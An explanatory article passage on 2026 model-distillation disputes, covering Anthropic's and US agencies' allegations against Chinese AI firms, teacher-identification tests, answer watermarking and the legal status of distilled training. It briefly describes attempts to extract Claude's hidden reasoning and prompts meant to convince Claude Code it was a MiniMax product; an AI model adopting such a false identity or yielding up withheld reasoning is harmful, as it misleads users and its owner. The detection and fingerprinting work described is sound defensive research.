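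A distilled model is different because its weights can come from one model and its training answers from another. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers written by DeepSeek's R1. Its weights come from Qwen, so a descent test should match it to Qwen rather than to R1, its teacher. That is why HuRef could score perfectly on distilled models while the subspace test missed two of FuseLLM's three teachers. A descent test with an AUC of 1 can therefore be useless for identifying a teacher. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats modified copies and distilled students as separate cases, and for students it assumes that the owner can write queries relevant to the task the student learned.

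A thief could also combine the first and third events by keeping stolen weights on a private server and publishing only a student trained on their output. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) simulated this by having a watermarked model continue 40,000 snippets of web text and training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the results. The student picked up the watermark, though a descent test would have traced the student to Llama.

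### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks, according to Lawfare. Google described one that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. The most detailed accusation, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), names three Chinese companies and reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

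| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

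Anthropic also used correlations between IP addresses and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. All of this evidence is about customers. The post uses "behavioral fingerprinting" to mean classifying traffic to Claude, and Anthropic cites no test of the rivals' models.

If the attribution is right, people at these companies queried Claude on a large scale under false pretences, but that doesn't directly show what they did with the answers. The prompts suggest that the answers were used for training, since many were requests for Claude to write out its reasoning step by step or to grade other answers. MiniMax also redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This is good circumstantial evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic described the logs without publishing them.

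DeepSeek accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges, but even that many could matter. In a later distillation experiment, 1,000 answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b raised a small Qwen model's maths test score from 39.8% to 53.4%.

The US government soon made similar claims. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

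In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, according to Digital Journal's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026). *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) identifies the model as Claude Fable 5 and the alleged method as large-scale distillation. The "stealing" in these reports is therefore the third event in the table, not the first.

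China rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers quickly pointed out that there was no public evidence of distillation (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record. (The exchange is in 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Chinese financial news report.) Anthropic's announcement puts Fable 5's launch on 9 June, which would leave five weeks before K3's release. Either period is too short to build a whole model, so the reply is a good answer to the claim that K3 was copied from scratch, but a weaker one to the claim that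 Moonshot used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, which can take days.

In September, three US agencies repeated the claim about K3 in a joint advisory and accused six companies, including Alibaba (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the advisory lists the American models and the skills they were allegedly used to teach, but it doesn't include the logs or test results behind these allegations.

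The advisory puts DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the source models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. R1 itself came out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, in which case the dates are wrong. These inconsistencies are a reason to want the underlying data, but they don't show that the main accusation is false.

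In September, Anthropic also accused Chinese companies of passing their customers' prompts to Claude and presenting the replies as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). This involves neither copied weights nor training. An auditor who tested such a service with a text-only method could get a perfect match with Claude and wrongly conclude that the company had stolen the weights.

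### Identifying a student's teacher

A public test of the suspect model could fill some of these gaps. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that shared word sequences were unreliable for identifying a student model's teacher. Part-of-speech patterns, such as frequent use of "adjective, noun, preposition", were more useful because students tended to copy them. The test assumed a fixed list of candidate teachers. The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) needs the student's weights, which an auditor seldom has.

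Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use probabilities. They call the method black-box, but it needs the suspect's probabilities for text the auditor supplies, so it is a gray-box method and rules out most commercial services. It also needs a reference model, ideally an earlier model from the suspect's own family that hadn't learned from any of the candidates. It works like this:

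1. Each candidate teacher answers the same questions, about 200 of them.
2. The suspect and the reference model both score every answer.
3. For each answer, the auditor subtracts the reference model's average logprob per token from the suspect's.
4. The candidate with the highest average difference is the likeliest teacher.

The calculation is the same as for the sequence-likelihood gap, but the text comes from a third model. These average logprobs are invented:

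| Teacher's answers | Suspect | Reference | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate A | −0.50 | −0.90 | 0.40 |
| Candidate B | −0.40 | −0.55 | 0.15 |
| Candidate C | −0.70 | −0.80 | 0.10 |

Both the suspect and the reference model predict B's answers best, perhaps because B writes in short, plain sentences. But the suspect improves on the reference model most when predicting A's answers, so A is the most likely teacher.

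Rawat and colleagues tested this on 19 student models they had trained themselves, mostly on about 1,000 answers each. The method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19. Without the reference model, the students' logprobs identified the right teacher for only two. In a separate run, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

The method also ranked R1 first among ten candidates for each of seven published models whose developers had openly trained them on R1's output. The questions didn't have to match the ones used in training, and even programming questions worked for students trained on maths.

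But the result can depend on the reference model. For a chat model taught by gpt-oss-120b, the method found the teacher when the reference was another chat model and failed when it was a model that had received only initial training. The method also had trouble when the researchers used a highly customised prompt format to get training data from the teacher, finding the right teacher for only two of four students. Showing the candidate teachers some of the student's answers as examples raised that to three.

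### Was there a teacher at all?

Ranking candidates always puts one of them first, even if the suspect had no teacher. Rawat and colleagues therefore look at the margin between the top two, which is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 in the example. They report distillation only if the margin is significantly above a threshold on two separate sets of questions and the same candidate ranks first on both. They also multiply the p-value by the number of other candidates to allow for having picked the best candidate.

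The tests are much worse at detecting whether the true teacher is among the candidates. It was included in half the test cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows how often the margin fell on the correct side of the threshold.

| How the researchers set the threshold | Test cases | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With other students of the same teachers | Their own students | 83% |
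| With students of other teachers only | Their own students | 61% |
| With other students of R1 | Published R1 students | 93% |
| With their own students, then applied unchanged | Published R1 students | 54% |

The second row is the closest to a dispute over Claude, because an auditor would seldom have a collection of known Claude students to use in setting the threshold. With an unfamiliar teacher, the full test also attributed 5 of the 19 students to a wrong teacher when the right one was not on the list. It made no such mistakes with familiar teachers, but detected only one of the seven students taught by Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning.

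Every model in these tests was a distilled student. The researchers simulated an innocent suspect by removing the true teacher from the candidates. The results therefore don't show how often the test would wrongly flag a developer that had never distilled anything.

Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. When Rawat and colleagues scored R1's final answers without its reasoning, the method didn't identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models. Many closed models, including some of those named in the allegations, show customers only a summary of their reasoning or none at all. Their owners have the full reasoning, so Anthropic could run a version of the test that a journalist couldn't. That version might still fail if the student had learned from a reconstruction of the reasoning rather than the original.

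Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, instead set the threshold by training "shadow" models, some on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, and comparing the suspect's score with both groups to get a p-value. The second group provides the undistilled comparison models that Rawat and colleagues lacked. The test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, but the experiments used only one teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, and one kind of student. An auditor would also have to guess how the developer trained the suspect model in order to build realistic shadow models.

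### Three uncertain cases

Rawat and colleagues applied their method to three well-known models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. Alibaba's QwQ-32B gave the clearest result. Its preview version appeared in November 2024, R1 in January 2025 and the final version in March. With the preview as the reference, R1 ranked first among the candidate teachers by a wide margin, so Alibaba may have used R1's output in training between the two releases.

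For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview came near the top. The researchers also looked at o1's habit of using unusual characters, comparing how well a model predicts o1's original text with how well it predicts a version that replaces those characters with codes. The gap was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students they had trained on o1's output, and at most 0.037 for models not expected to have learned from o1. R1's gap was 0.937, about 13 times the largest gap among the known students. This looks like strong evidence, though general progress could account for part of the gap because the reference was a much older DeepSeek model.

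The third case shows what can happen without a suitable reference. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the researchers used GPT-2 XL, which is from 2019, and the top candidates were R1 and the QwQ preview. Taken at face value, this would mean that OpenAI had distilled a Chinese model. Rawat and colleagues call the conclusion "highly uncertain", partly because R1 and QwQ may themselves have learned from o1. They present all three cases as preliminary. (One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped to fund the work, so independent researchers should repeat the comparisons involving its rivals.)

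### Learning from a model without querying it

The score reflects everything that changed between the reference model and the suspect. If the suspect's developer collected new web pages after the reference model was trained, those pages would contain many answers that people had copied from popular chatbots. The suspect would then predict the chatbots' style better than the reference model did, even if the developer had never queried them. Adding several popular chatbots to the candidates would help distinguish this from distillation, since web text should raise the scores of more than one, but it wouldn't help much if most of the copied answers came from a single chatbot.

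Shared datasets are harder to rule out. A separate team trained s1.1-32B, one of the seven published R1 students, on a dataset of R1's answers. If someone publishes a similar dataset of Claude's answers, any company can train on it without opening an account with Anthropic. A teacher test might not distinguish the resulting model from one trained on answers collected through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

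If R1 learned from o1, a model trained on R1 may carry traces of o1. These traces could mislead a distillation test, much as shared ancestry can mislead a descent test. Some developers also have one model write the training answers and another rewrite them, and Rawat and colleagues don't know which of the two their method would identify.

A model's claim to be Claude is weaker evidence of its origin than the result of any of these tests. The web has many conversations in which a chatbot gives its name, so a model can pick up the phrase by accident. An operator can also change the name with one line of hidden instructions. The joint advisory accuses MiniMax of trying to use prompts to convince Anthropic's Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

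### Marking the answers

A provider can avoid some of these problems by marking its answers before anyone trains on them. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) uses a stand-in for the student to choose the teacher's words, favouring those that would make a student trained on them easiest to detect. The paper reports stronger detection than earlier watermarks with little loss of quality, even when the student's design is unknown.

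*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) measured how much marked material a student model needs to pick up a fingerprint. The researchers planted a fingerprint in a teacher model's answers to school maths problems, then trained each student on 1,000 of the teacher's answers to a mixture of maths and general questions. A student trained on no maths answers gave the fingerprint reply to none of 100 maths questions, while one trained on 50 maths answers gave it to 57, well above the threshold of 22. No student gave it to the general questions. A provider would therefore have to mark the subjects that a rival is likely to copy.

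Watermark tests also need comparison models, because in the experiment with stolen and distilled weights, student models trained on unmarked text triggered the test slightly more often than the intended 1%. Rawat and colleagues also cite work showing that further training can weaken or remove watermarks.

A provider could also send a particular mark only to the accounts it suspects. If the mark later appeared in a rival's model, it would link those accounts to the model's training data, which traffic logs alone can't do. The mark would be unlikely to have come from ordinary web text, although someone could have resold or published the marked answers. The US agencies already recommend altering the replies sent to suspected distillers, but their aim is to make the replies less useful for training.

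### What would a positive test add in law?

In its post, Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China, alleges a breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Logs are the best evidence for much of this claim. If a company opened accounts under false names to get around the restrictions, it broke the terms whether or not it trained a model. A teacher test would help show a breach of a term that forbids using the answers to train a rival model. It wouldn't show who had agreed to that term, and a company that bought answers from a reseller or downloaded them may not have agreed to any terms.

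Even a test that perfectly identified a student model's teacher would add little to a copyright claim, because it's unclear whether the law protects the teacher's answers at all. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, points out that copyright protects original human expression, and that an American court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that an author must be human. If nobody owns the copyright in Claude's answers, training on them doesn't infringe copyright, at least under traditional doctrine. Copyright also doesn't cover methods or functional behaviour, which is much of what a student learns.

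The White House and the agencies call the information "proprietary", which sounds more like a trade-secret claim. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The Act prohibits getting such information by misrepresentation but allows reverse engineering. An answer that a provider sends to any paying customer is hard to call secret. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate, and Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's. If a suspect model had become unusually good at predicting reasoning that Anthropic had never shown anyone, that would support the claim, though the accuser would still have to show how the company got the reasoning.

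A trade-secret claim is much more straightforward when the weights were stolen. If a descent test matches a model to weights that the owner never released, that is evidence that someone obtained the secret files. The owner would then need access logs or testimony to show who took them and whether the company knew.

Others see distillation as ordinary learning. Karim compares it to a student who attends a professor's public lectures, takes careful notes and later teaches a shorter course. The comparison is less convincing if the student uses thousands of false names to get into the lectures, but that objection is to how the company got the answers, not to learning from them. Anthropic itself calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says that leading developers routinely distil their own models. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice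 begins. A teacher test can't settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept that one model learned from the other.
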